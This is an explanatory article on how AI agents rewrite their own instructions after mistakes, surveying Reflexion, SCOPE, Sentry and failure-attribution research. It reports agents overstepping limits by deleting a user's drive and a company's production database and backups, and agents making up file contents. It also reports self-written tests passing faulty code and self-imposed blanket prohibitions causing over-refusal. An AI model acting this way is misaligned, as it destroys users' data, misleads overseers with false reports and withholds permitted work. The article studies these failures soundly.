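# How AI agents revise their own instructions after mistakes, and how reliable this is

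## What it means for an agent to rewrite its own instructions

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, a database or an email account, and receives the result of each step. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. When the model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and feeds the output back as new text, and the model then writes the next command. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have let agents write advice to themselves after a failure and read it before they act again.

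When an agent rewrites its own instructions, the underlying model stays the same. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which normally don't change after the agent makes a mistake. The instruction text can change. This is the written guidance the model reads before it acts, including the designer's system prompt and anything the agent has added.

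In some products, the instruction text is a folder of ordinary files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent program OpenClaw copies such files into the system prompt every time the model takes a turn. The agent can edit any of them. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a starter file for new users, includes instructions for the agent to update the file when it learns a lesson and to document mistakes so it doesn't repeat them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly starts every conversation by loading files that people write and notes that the model writes from its user's corrections.

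### An example and a formula

Suppose a user's laptop is nearly full, and she asks an agent to free twenty gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one called "render_tmp", takes "tmp" to mean temporary, and deletes it. Her video editor was using that folder, so it crashes and she loses an afternoon's work. She tells the agent, which reviews what it did and adds a line to its instructions: "Before deleting a folder, check whether a running program has files open in it."

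The trajectory is the full record of the attempt (the listing, the reasoning about the folder's name, the delete command, the crash). External feedback is evidence of success or failure that does not come from the model's own opinion. Here it is the user's complaint, but it could also be a test result or an error message. Reflection is the step in which the model reads the trajectory and its outcome and writes advice, which is called a lesson.

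Such accidents have happened. AI Incident Database's *Report 7050* reproduces a 2025 news story in which Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while clearing a project cache. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a worse case from April 2026, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted a rental-management company's live data and backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

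In symbols, let θ stand for the weights and s for the instruction text. At step k the agent has a history h of everything it has seen and done so far in the task, and it draws its next action a from a probability distribution, its policy π:

a_k ~ π_θ(a | h_k, s)

The attempt leaves a trajectory t, a sequence of observations and actions, and some feedback r. Then the text changes and the weights do not:

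s′ = f(s, t, r),  θ′ = θ

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines f more generally, so that it can also change the model, its tools and how several agents work together. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) uses the narrow version, in which the policy also conditions on the lesson.

In practice, f is usually a language model, often the one that runs the agent, prompted to read the old text and the trajectory and write something better. It may misread the trajectory. It may also drop parts of the old text, since a text that only grew would soon be too long for the model to read. In a hypothetical example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third. Du also points out that the agent's decisions determine what goes into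 memory, which then shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can do harm for many steps.

The inputs t and r to f matter a good deal. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) reports an experiment in which models repeatedly rewrote expert-written procedures without these inputs, so they had no task, run or judgment to go on. Every model performed worse with the rewritten versions, by 15 points on average on one benchmark after thirty rounds. The rewriting made the procedures more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and the expert's unusual knowledge was lost first.

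A lesson written into s makes an action less likely but cannot rule it out. In its documentation, Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. It directs users who need a guaranteed block to a separate program that runs before each tool call. The PocketOS case seems to illustrate this limit. The headline of Hughes-Castleberry's article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, comes from the agent's own statement after the deletion. An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about why it acted, but the article also relays earlier complaints that Cursor ignored its users' rules.

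### Three time scales, and training

An agent can revise its instructions at three different moments, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

During a task, the agent in the example might see the editor crash, add "check for open files first" to its plan, and continue with the remaining folders. Between attempts at the same task, someone would restore the disk to its original state and the agent would start over with the new rule. Across tasks, the rule would still be in the file next month, when a different person asks the agent to tidy a server.

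Surveys tend to draw only one distinction, between correction within an episode and learning across tasks. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) draws it, and Gao and colleagues draw nearly the same one. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) also draws it, and explicitly counts retries of a single problem as correction within an episode. There are good reasons to treat retries as a separate category. A retry requires a reset, which is easy in a simulator or a programming sandbox but often unavailable elsewhere. Retries also reward facts that are useless on other tasks, such as "The large file is in the third folder", which helps only on another attempt with the same disk.

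Learning across tasks is more ambitious. In *RefCon* (2026), the agent starts with an empty memory. It handles each task with the current memory in its prompt, then distils the trajectory into the memory for the next task, without ever seeing the right answers. *EvoClinician* (2026) applies the idea to simulated medical diagnosis. Between cases, the system edits both the prompt of the agent that questions the patient and a separate store of advice. It learns from a judge's score from 0 to 100 and the cost of the investigation, but never sees the true diagnosis.

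Training instead changes θ, adjusting the weights by calculation over many examples, and the result holds whatever text the model is reading. Changing s takes less computation and is easier to inspect. A person can read a bad rule and delete it, which nobody can do with a few million slightly altered weights. But the text takes up room in the prompt, and it helps only if the model can carry out the instructions and does so.

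*Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent accumulated written knowledge with each episode, but its success rate barely changed and its errors did not become rarer. Apparently, notes do little to make up for a missing skill. The same study also trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about tables, then renamed the tools at test time to see how well learning stored in the weights handles changed conditions. One line of text ought to be enough to deal with a renamed tool. The study concludes that the choice between text and weights should depend on the kind of task, and may need to change as learning goes on.

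### Reflexion

The loop took its now familiar form in 2023. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set out to get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, without touching any weights. Shinn and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An actor, a language model with tools, attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
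2. An evaluator scores the trajectory. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the known answer, a set of program tests, a hand-written rule or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The software adds the note to the actor's memory, resets the environment, and the actor tries again. The memory holds only the last one to three notes.

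In one of the paper's logs, an agent in a text-only simulated room had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug and the lamp on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2, where there was no lamp, and twice tried to switch the lamp on. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. The second attempt succeeded, although the agent still picked up the mug first. Going by the log, the order of the search was never the problem. The note seems to have helped because it recorded where the lamp was, which would be no use in any other room.

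The results made the method famous. On ALFWorld, the set of household tasks that room comes from, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds of trials. The same agent retrying without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On questions that require reading several Wikipedia passages, an agent that wrote a reflection scored 8 percentage points higher than one that was only shown its last attempt. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the system scored 91%, compared with 80% for plain GPT-4.

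Shinn and colleagues also reported where the loop failed. On a second Python benchmark, MBPP, it did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77% against 80%) because faulty programs too often passed the tests the agent wrote for itself. On WebShop, a simulated online store, they stopped after four trials with no sign of improvement. A weak open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% with or without the loop. On fifty hard Rust programming problems, reflection without tests lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, early evidence that agents may judge their own work poorly.

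These results are dated, since they came from GPT-3 and GPT-4 on tasks that are easy by today's standards, but the design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) runs the Reflexion loop with a memory of at most three notes. Many newer systems propose several candidate texts and keep the one that scores highest, although Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found that this selection was no better than chance at telling helpful candidates from harmful ones.

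### Safety and adaptability

Reflexion's benchmarks measured whether the agent finished the task and had no way to record damage it did along the way. Damage to simulated objects has no real consequences, but an agent with access to real files needs to both finish the task and avoid doing damage.

The first is safety. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the agent carries out. For example, a tester might ask the agent to wipe a company's backups before an audit and see whether it complies. This measure would not count the disk accident, because the user's request was innocent and the harm came from how the agent fulfilled it. A fair test of safety also has to count harmful actions the agent takes while doing permitted work.

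The second goal is adaptability, the ability to keep completing permitted work, including new kinds of task and tasks whose conditions have changed. Other authors use similar terms differently. Du's "adaptivity", for example, is a system's capacity to update from feedback without full retraining. An agent that rewrites its rules after every job could be highly adaptive in Du's sense and still become less able to do the next job. One symptom of lost adaptability is over-refusal, which means declining harmless, permitted requests.

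If the agent in the example had instead written "Never delete anything" and obeyed it, the attack success rate on malicious deletion requests would drop to zero. But the agent would also refuse to free up space on a user's full disk, or to erase a customer's personal data when she asks, which the firm may be legally required to do. It could also still destroy a file without breaking the rule, by overwriting it with an empty one. The rule about open files would have prevented this accident while still allowing most clean-ups, though it would not protect a folder that no program has open but someone will need later.

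Which of the two rules looks better depends on what the feedback r measures. If r counts only complaints about lost files, "never delete anything" scores perfectly. If r measures gigabytes freed, both rules seem to get in the way, and an agent reflecting on its results might well recommend deleting faster. As a compromise, the advice in OpenClaw's template is to prefer the trash folder to permanent deletion, because files in the trash can be recovered. But the trash on the user's laptop is on the same full disk, so moving files there frees no space until somebody empties it.

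## Noticing a mistake and finding its cause

To learn from a mistake, an agent has to notice it and then work out which step went wrong. If it picks the wrong step, it may write a rule against something harmless. In the disk example, the agent learned from the user's complaint that something had gone wrong, but it had to work out for itself where it went wrong between reading the folder's name and sending the delete command.

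### Where feedback comes from

The easiest feedback to get is the agent's own review of its work, which needs no other model or person and can be repeated as often as needed. But an agent reviewing its work right after the delete command would probably have judged the disk job a success, since the space was free and the editor had not crashed yet.

A second model can do the reviewing instead, like the judge that scored EvoClinician's simulated diagnoses. It may assess the agent's choices more fairly because it didn't make them. But it usually reads the same log as the agent, so it misses anything the log leaves out, and adding more reviewers doesn't fix that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running coding agents, warns that combining several automated reviewers does not by itself make their verdicts on a failure reliable.

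Tests and error messages don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but they are narrow. A test checks only what its writer thought of. If the agent wrote the test, the result depends on the agent's own judgment again, which is how faulty programs passed in Reflexion's MBPP runs. Tests can also fail when the agent has done nothing wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out a broken dependency, stale test data, a missing permission or a test with unstable results before blaming the agent. One way to do this is differential testing, which means running the same work again with one thing changed, such as a fresh environment, to see whether the failure comes from the work or the environment. An agent that skips this check could write itself a lesson about a bug it didn't cause.

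Users notice harm that no test covers, but they tend to complain late, and they describe what was lost without identifying the step that caused it. Some failures produce no complaint and no error message. In Du's example, an agent moves the wrong record out of its working memory, its next answer is slightly worse, and nothing in the logs shows why. In safety work, feedback can also be a warning that an action was dangerous, even if it did no damage that time.

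Careful human review of the whole log is probably the most trustworthy way to find the cause of a mistake, but it is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label the causes of 184 failed runs. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

### Self-correction without outside evidence

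In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time usually became less accurate when they reviewed their answers to reasoning questions and answered again. The models had no hint about whether their first answers were right. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Early results had suggested that a model could improve its answers just by rereading them.

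Huang and colleagues also explained why some earlier papers had found gains. In those experiments, the software compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one, but an agent doing ordinary work has no known solution to check against.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback or when developers had trained it for correction on a large scale. They found no convincing success when a model produced the feedback by prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

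These results are out of date, since the models are several generations old. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examined why models miss their own errors by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own half-finished answer. The fourteen open models tested often corrected the error when it came from the user but carried on past it when it appeared to be their own. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot, and its average rate was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models evidently could correct these errors but didn't. Tsui suspects the cause is the training data, because people rarely write down a mistake and then its correction. Reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers seems to teach models to correct themselves. Current frontier models have had a lot of this training, so the blind spot may well be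 smaller in them.

An agent that reflects on a finished run usually reads the log as input, much as if someone else had written it. Based on Tsui's result, this should help it catch slips. It won't help with mistakes caused by a false belief, such as that "tmp" always means temporary, because the model will still hold that belief when it reviews the log.

For instruction texts, Chen's experiment, in which blind rewriting made expert procedures worse, is not encouraging either.

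### The break-even sum

Whether a second look pays depends on how often it fixes a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Let c be the share of answers that are right at the start, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − c)f − cb

If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and fixes 30% of its errors on review, it gains 6 tasks. If it also spoils 5% of the tasks it had right, it loses 4, for a net gain of 2. If it spoils 10%, it loses 8, for a net loss of 2. The agent breaks even when the share of correct tasks it spoils is b = f(1 − c)/c, where c is the share of tasks it got right at first and f is the share of errors it fixes. In this example, b is 7.5%.

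The more accurate an agent already is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before it loses accuracy overall. At 95% accuracy with the same f, it can gain at most 1.5 points, and spoiling 1.6% of the right answers cancels that. This probably explains much of GPT-4's loss on the maths problems, where it had few wrong answers to fix.

In *NLPG*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B revise 143 of its answers on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions about a text's form. At the start, 52 answers passed the official checker and 91 failed. The revision fixed 8 of the 91 and broke 1 of the 52, so in the formula f was about 8.8% and b about 1.9%. The pass rate rose from 36.4% to 41.3%. With the same two rates, an agent that started above roughly 82% would have lost accuracy, though that threshold is very rough because b is based on a single broken answer.

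The test was also easier than ordinary use. The checker had already sorted the answers, so the model got a diagnosis for each failing answer and only an instruction to preserve what was already right for each passing one. An agent working alone would also have to sort the answers.

A little more algebra shows what outside evidence contributes. Suppose a checker flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share a of the right ones, and the agent revises only what the checker flags. If it repairs a share p of the flagged wrong answers and ruins a share q of the flagged right ones, then:

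f = dp,  b = aq

When a test is good, a is close to zero, so revision is unlikely to do harm even if the agent revises badly. When a model judges its own work, a may be high, and the effect of revision then depends on q. An agent with a poor checker should therefore revise less often.

The sum counts every task equally. For an agent with access to real files, it also needs to weight tasks by their consequences, because deleting one database does more harm than tidying many folders does good.

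### Which step caused the failure

Suppose the agent knows that it failed. To write a useful lesson, it still has to find the step to blame. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a measurable task with a benchmark called Who&When. They define a decisive error as a step with the following property: replace the action at that step with a correct one, let the later steps follow from it correctly, and the run succeeds. A run can contain several such steps, so the benchmark takes the earliest:

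t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

In the disk example, the agent would have prevented the accident if it had taken a correct action instead of running the delete command, or if it had read the folder's name correctly earlier on. The misreading came first, so it is the step that meets the definition. A lesson about that step would be something like "Don't guess a folder's purpose from its name", but the agent wrote a rule about open files. Either rule would have prevented the accident, though they would lead to different behaviour next time. Even correctly identifying the step doesn't determine what the lesson should be.

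The 184 failed runs come from 127 systems in which several agents take turns, each with its own role. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions that mostly require searching the web and reading files. An algorithm generated all but one of the systems using GPT-4o, and their logs have at most 10 steps. People built the other system, Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, while random guessing would average about 11.6% across the two groups of logs. On the longest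 logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

External feedback also helped with diagnosis, at least on the short logs. The step-by-step reader found the decisive error in 25.5% of those cases when it was given the right answer to the original question, compared with 15.3% without it. On the long logs, it did slightly worse with the answer than without (7.0% against 8.8%).

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models on logs from the same benchmark, using plain prompts. The table compares their results with GPT-4o's step-by-step scores, averaged over the runs with and without the right answer.

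| Reader of the log | Exact step found, short logs | Exact step found, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The newer models' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the two Claude models would differ by a single log on the long ones. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, and the newer models may have seen some of it in training. Even so, the improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be noise. Even these strong models misidentify the faulty step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

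*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. A model first works out which earlier steps each step relied on. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected later. Finally, it checks whether a correct alternative was available at each candidate step, and whether taking it would have rescued the run. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth. A second agent overlooked the film when it compared the lists, so the final answer was five instead of six. The comparison caused the error, since the retrieval was correct and the last step only repeated the wrong number.

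With GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 logs, while the best of Zhang's three simple methods found it in 31.5% with the same model. GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 47% with plain prompting when its two scores are pooled. A stronger model therefore seems to achieve most of this improvement without the more complex method, although the two teams tested on different sets of logs.

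On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the method reached 80.3%. This figure may overstate how well it would work in practice, because the benchmark's failures were made by inserting errors into runs, and inserted errors seem much easier to spot. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found 69.7% of the inserted errors, compared with 17.9% of the errors in the original benchmark. The method named the kind of error correctly only 41% of the time. This may matter more for an agent that writes its own lessons, since a lesson has to describe what was wrong with the step.

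Deng and colleagues also tested whether better diagnosis leads to better instructions by feeding their diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns trajectories into reusable written procedures. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. This is the most direct evidence here that finding the right cause improves later performance, though Deng and colleagues were testing their own method.

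Models may miss the faulty step partly because they fail to use information already in their internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to identify the responsible step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of the short logs and the probe found it in 47.6%. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own score to 30.2%. However, the probe had learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had not, so the comparison may exaggerate how much usable information the activations already contained.

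Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a model's raw internal states barely distinguish the step that caused a failure from the others. They trained an additional network on about 2,500 successful and failed runs to get a usable signal, and it beat the strongest rival method on Who&When by 5.7 points on short logs and 9.2 on long ones. This method requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

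According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), developers cannot reliably find the cause of a mistake in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. The same work introduced a benchmark with complete records, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using them. An agent reviewing its own run could also have complete records if the software around it saves the inputs.

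When the evidence fits several causes equally well, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the cause as unresolved. Reflexion has no such option and produces a note after every failed attempt, whether or not the log supports one.

### How a false lesson confirms itself

A wrong guess about the cause of a mistake matters more because later experience often doesn't correct it, particularly when the same model acts, judges the result and writes the lesson.

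Imagine an agent tries to book a meeting room and includes an optional field in its request. The booking service is down for maintenance and returns an error. The agent sees the unusual field next to the error in its log and writes "The booking service rejects requests with this field". The next day the service is back up, and the agent's request goes through without the field, so the lesson looks right. Du describes the central risk of reflection as this kind of self-reinforcing error, in which an agent concludes that a certain call always fails, never makes it again, and so never gets the evidence that would overturn its belief.

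Wrong rules are hardest to discover when they forbid something, because the agent stops taking the forbidden action and doesn't find out whether it would have worked. If an agent wrongly tells itself always to do something, it will keep doing it and may see it fail. Agents are also likely to write prohibitions after an accident.

A successful retry can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. Reflexion's note about the mug and the lamp was wrong about the cause of the failure, but the next attempt succeeded, so anyone judging the note by that attempt would have thought the diagnosis was good.

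Du describes a related risk, over-generalisation, in which the agent blindly applies a lesson from one setting to another. He adds that the harm grows the longer the agent runs, because a bad note can influence thousands of decisions in an agent that runs for weeks.

One remedy is to make the agent cite the specific episodes behind each lesson. For example, it might have to cite three actual failures to support a claim that a service is unreliable. This discourages unsupported lessons and lets a person check the episodes and disagree. Du considers it only a partial fix, because the cited episodes may be unrepresentative. Three bookings that failed during the same maintenance window should count as only one piece of evidence. He also mentions confidence scores, checks against other memories and expiry dates, but considers them all underdeveloped. Expiry dates seem especially suited to false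 prohibitions, since the agent will eventually try the forbidden action again.

Another remedy is to wait for several failures before changing anything. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Their automated readers were usually wrong about individual runs of Magentic-One, but when the researchers added up the verdicts, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Adding up verdicts partly cancels out scattered errors, but not errors that all lean the same way.

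Liu and colleagues built a system, NLPG, around this idea. It works on agents made of fixed modules, for instance one that writes search queries, one that summarises the results and one that composes the answer. It runs as follows:

1. The agent works through a batch of tasks with its instructions frozen, and the benchmark's checker marks each result.
2. For each failure, a critic model starts from the final answer and works backwards through the modules. It passes feedback only along connections that the run actually used.
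3. Where the critic finds a fault, it writes a short correction for that module. The prompt forbids copying names, dates or answers from the task.
4. The software groups matching corrections from different runs, scores them and drops unsafe or overly specific ones.
5. The new set of instructions takes effect only if it does well enough on separate tasks. Each module then reads at most three or four of the highest-scoring instructions.

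The score of a correction is, slightly simplified:

w = (n / N) · α · κ

Here n is the number of different runs that led to the correction, N is the number of evaluated runs for that module, α is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and κ is the critic's confidence. Suppose a module has 40 evaluated runs. A correction from six of them, with a confidence of 0.9, scores 0.135. A correction from one run scores only 0.025, even with a confidence of 1. The formula only ranks corrections, so a one-off correction could still get through when there are few others. A separate support threshold prevents this, in line with the system's stated rule of keeping only updates that several examples support.

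With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 42.3% to 73.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different documents. It rose from 36.9% to 44.0% on IFBench, and from 35.3% to 59.3% on HoVer, a test of checking claims against evidence. On the main measure of each of six benchmarks, the system beat the strongest competitor that Liu and colleagues list by 2.2 to 23.1 points.

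Requiring several examples seems sensible, but it is unclear how much the rule contributed to this. When Liu and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time, the score on 150 IFBench tasks fell by 3.3 to 5.3 points, which is only five to eight answers. None of these tests compared lessons from several failures with lessons from one.

Diagnoses were sometimes wrong even with an outside checker. In an audit of 98 failed IFBench answers, 77.6% of the diagnoses identified a requirement that the answer had actually broken. Correct diagnoses didn't guarantee repairs. In the experiment that fixed 8 of 91 failures, a second version of the prompt also listed the official identifiers of the broken requirements, but it fixed only 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the small model's main difficulty was satisfying several requirements at once.

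Counting failures can also put the blame on a harmless step. If the agent begins every run by listing the folders, every failed run contains a folder listing, so a critic that wrongly blames the listings could find plenty of support for a rule against them. Catching this mistake requires checking how often successful runs contain the same step, which NLPG's score doesn't do. The votes also aren't independent, because the same critic reads all the failures and can repeat the same misunderstanding each time. Testing the new instructions on separate tasks would expose the bad rule only if the agent needed folder listings to complete those tasks.

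## Changing instructions while the task is running

An agent that reflects only after finishing a task can't use the lesson in that task. If it makes a mistake at step 5 of 30, it takes the remaining 25 steps with the same instructions that led to the mistake. In the disk example, it could delete several more folders that other programs were using. Reflexion would let the agent start over with a better note, but the user's disk can't be reset for a second attempt.

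In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) use the step-5 example to argue that agents should revise their instructions during the task. They found that mistakes tend to come early, with more than 40% of the 49 errors they timed happening at the first step.

Pei and colleagues went through 1.5 million lines of agent logs and found that agents often ignored error messages, even though the messages were in their history. In about 70 cases, an agent called a tool by a generic name when the error message listed the correct one. In more than 180, an agent used up its retries on a blocked website without trying another source. Some agents that couldn't open a file made up its contents and gave a confident answer based on them. Pei and colleagues' method, SCOPE, therefore turns the error into a lesson and adds it to the instructions, which the agent reads at every later step.

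### How SCOPE works

Pei and colleagues built SCOPE around a team of four agents. A planner hands out work to agents that search the web, analyse data and operate a browser. Each agent has its own instruction text, which SCOPE revises separately:

1. After an error or a successful step, a generator model reads the trajectory and the current instructions and writes two candidate lessons of one to three lines each. After an error it looks for a rule that would have prevented it, and after a success it looks for a faster or better method.
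2. A selector model picks the better candidate.
3. A classifier model discards duplicates, decides whether the lesson is tactical (for this task only) or strategic (for any task), and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1. Strategic lessons that score at least 0.85 carry over to later tasks. The others last until the current task ends.
4. The software rebuilds the instruction text from the designer's original prompt, the strategic lessons and this task's tactical lessons. The agent takes its next step with the new text.
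5. When a subject area, such as tool use or efficiency, has more than ten strategic lessons, an optimiser model reconciles contradictions, deletes lessons that a broader one covers, and merges similar ones. It aims for eight.

In one logged run, SCOPE accepted a lesson nine seconds after the error, and the agent began its next step four seconds later.

The system relies entirely on models' opinions for quality control. Nothing checks whether a lesson helped, so a wrong diagnosis at step 5 can enter the instructions at step 6. The confidence threshold seems to matter. Accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, was 57.0% with the threshold at 0.85, but about 47% at 0.50 or 0.95. However, Pei and colleagues checked the threshold on the same benchmark they used to measure the system, which may inflate the result a little. The classifier is also strict. Only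 320 of 1,570 attempts to write a lesson produced one that lasted beyond its task, mostly because the classifier rejected duplicates.

One of SCOPE's seven subject areas is safety, meaning the prevention of harmful outcomes. None of the 111 lessons that GPT-4.1 wrote from GAIA were about safety, and two of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 163 were. This isn't surprising, because the tasks gave the agents little to damage. SCOPE's results therefore concern getting work done and provide almost no evidence about harm.

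### SCOPE's results

| Benchmark | Unchanged agents | With ACE | With SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 14.2% | 23.7% | 38.6% |
| GAIA | 32.7% | 38.2% | 57.0% |
| DeepSearch (combining facts from many documents) | 14.0% | 23.0% | 32.0% |

ACE is a method that maintains a playbook. Every system in this table had two tries at each task and got credit if either succeeded. The unchanged agents used the same instructions both times. SCOPE used two versions of its instructions, one revised for efficiency and the other for thoroughness. For websites that refused access, the efficient version gained a rule to pass the job to the search agent, while the thorough version gained a rule to look for an archived copy.

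This second version accounts for much of SCOPE's gain on GAIA. It raised the score from 46.1% to 57.0%, while all the other components together added 13 points. But an agent doing real work would have two answers and no way to know which was right, so the versions' separate scores of 44.9% and 46.1% are a better estimate of what a user would get from one run. Both are still well above the 32.7% that the unchanged agents scored with two tries.

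It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from revising the instructions during the task. Pei and colleagues adapted ACE so that it also updated at every step, so SCOPE's lead over ACE can't be due to updating earlier. In their ablations, they added or removed one component at a time, but they never held the lessons back until the end of each task. Some of the gain must come from strategic lessons that the agents learned on earlier tasks. If mid-task revision were the main source of the gain, the longest tasks should improve the most. On GAIA's hardest level, which has the longest runs, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 30.8%, which is consistent with solving 8 of 26 tasks instead of 6.

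Extra steps and reflection alone explain little of SCOPE's improvement. Giving the unchanged agents 50% more steps raised their GAIA score by only 0.4 points. On a sample of 100 exam questions, having the agents reflect after every step, without adding lessons to their instructions, raised accuracy from 15% to 16% and more than doubled the number of model calls. SCOPE reached 36% with 4% more calls, though its longer instructions meant that the models read two and a half times as much text. SCOPE also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.4, raising its GAIA score from 49.8% to 67.3% and reducing its errors from 1,083 to 473.

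The lessons' position in the prompt also mattered. When Pei and colleagues put them in the system prompt, the agents made 1,461 errors and solved 46.1% of GAIA. When they put the lessons next to the user's request instead, errors fell to 1,000 and accuracy fell to 41.2%. They attribute this to the agents treating lessons next to the request as direct orders, following them too literally and stopping early. Most of these errors were probably harmless, such as failed tool calls. Even so, the agents that made the fewest errors did so partly by doing less of the work.

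### How Sentry works

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, also correct the agent mid-task, but they keep lessons out of its instructions until it is in trouble. Their system runs beside the agent:

1. At each step, a detector model looks at the action the agent has proposed and at its last five cycles of reasoning, action and observation.
2. If the environment can't execute the action, for example because an argument is missing, Sentry starts a hard repair. It returns the action to the agent with the required format and asks for a corrected version.
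3. If the action is valid, the detector looks for stalled progress, such as repeating a search, and for poor grounding, such as claiming something that the agent's observations don't support. Either one starts a soft repair. Sentry picks at most five lessons from its playbook that match the diagnosis and sends them to the agent with the evidence of the failure and some general advice.
4. After a soft repair, a verifier model watches the next ten cycles and judges whether the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and resumed useful work. It can't see the benchmark's score.
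5. If the agent has recovered, Sentry adds a lesson to the playbook that describes the warning signs and the remedy. Otherwise it stores nothing.

A typical lesson from WebShop, the simulated store, is that when a search keeps returning the same irrelevant page, the agent should change one meaningful part of the query instead of repeating it.

When the small model Qwen3.5-9B ran both the agent and Sentry, mean reward on 100 WebShop tasks rose from 0.170 to 0.468. The best competing method that intervenes during a task reached 0.264. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the share of checks passed rose from 25.6% to 38.5%. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the agent solved 30% of 50 tasks, up from 20%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, WebShop reward rose from 0.192 to 0.531. Across the four benchmarks, Sentry used about one and a half times as many tokens (the units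 of text a model reads and writes) as the agent alone.

The WebShop figure is based on a reward that gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the customer's requirements. The unaided agent bought something in 23 of 100 tasks, and 6 of those purchases were fully correct. With Sentry, it bought something in 79 tasks and got 14 fully right. Imperfect purchases therefore rose from 17 to 65. Several of the example lessons push the agent to commit to a purchase, especially when it is running out of steps. That is a good strategy on a benchmark where buying nothing scores zero, but a real customer might prefer no purchase to an imperfect one.

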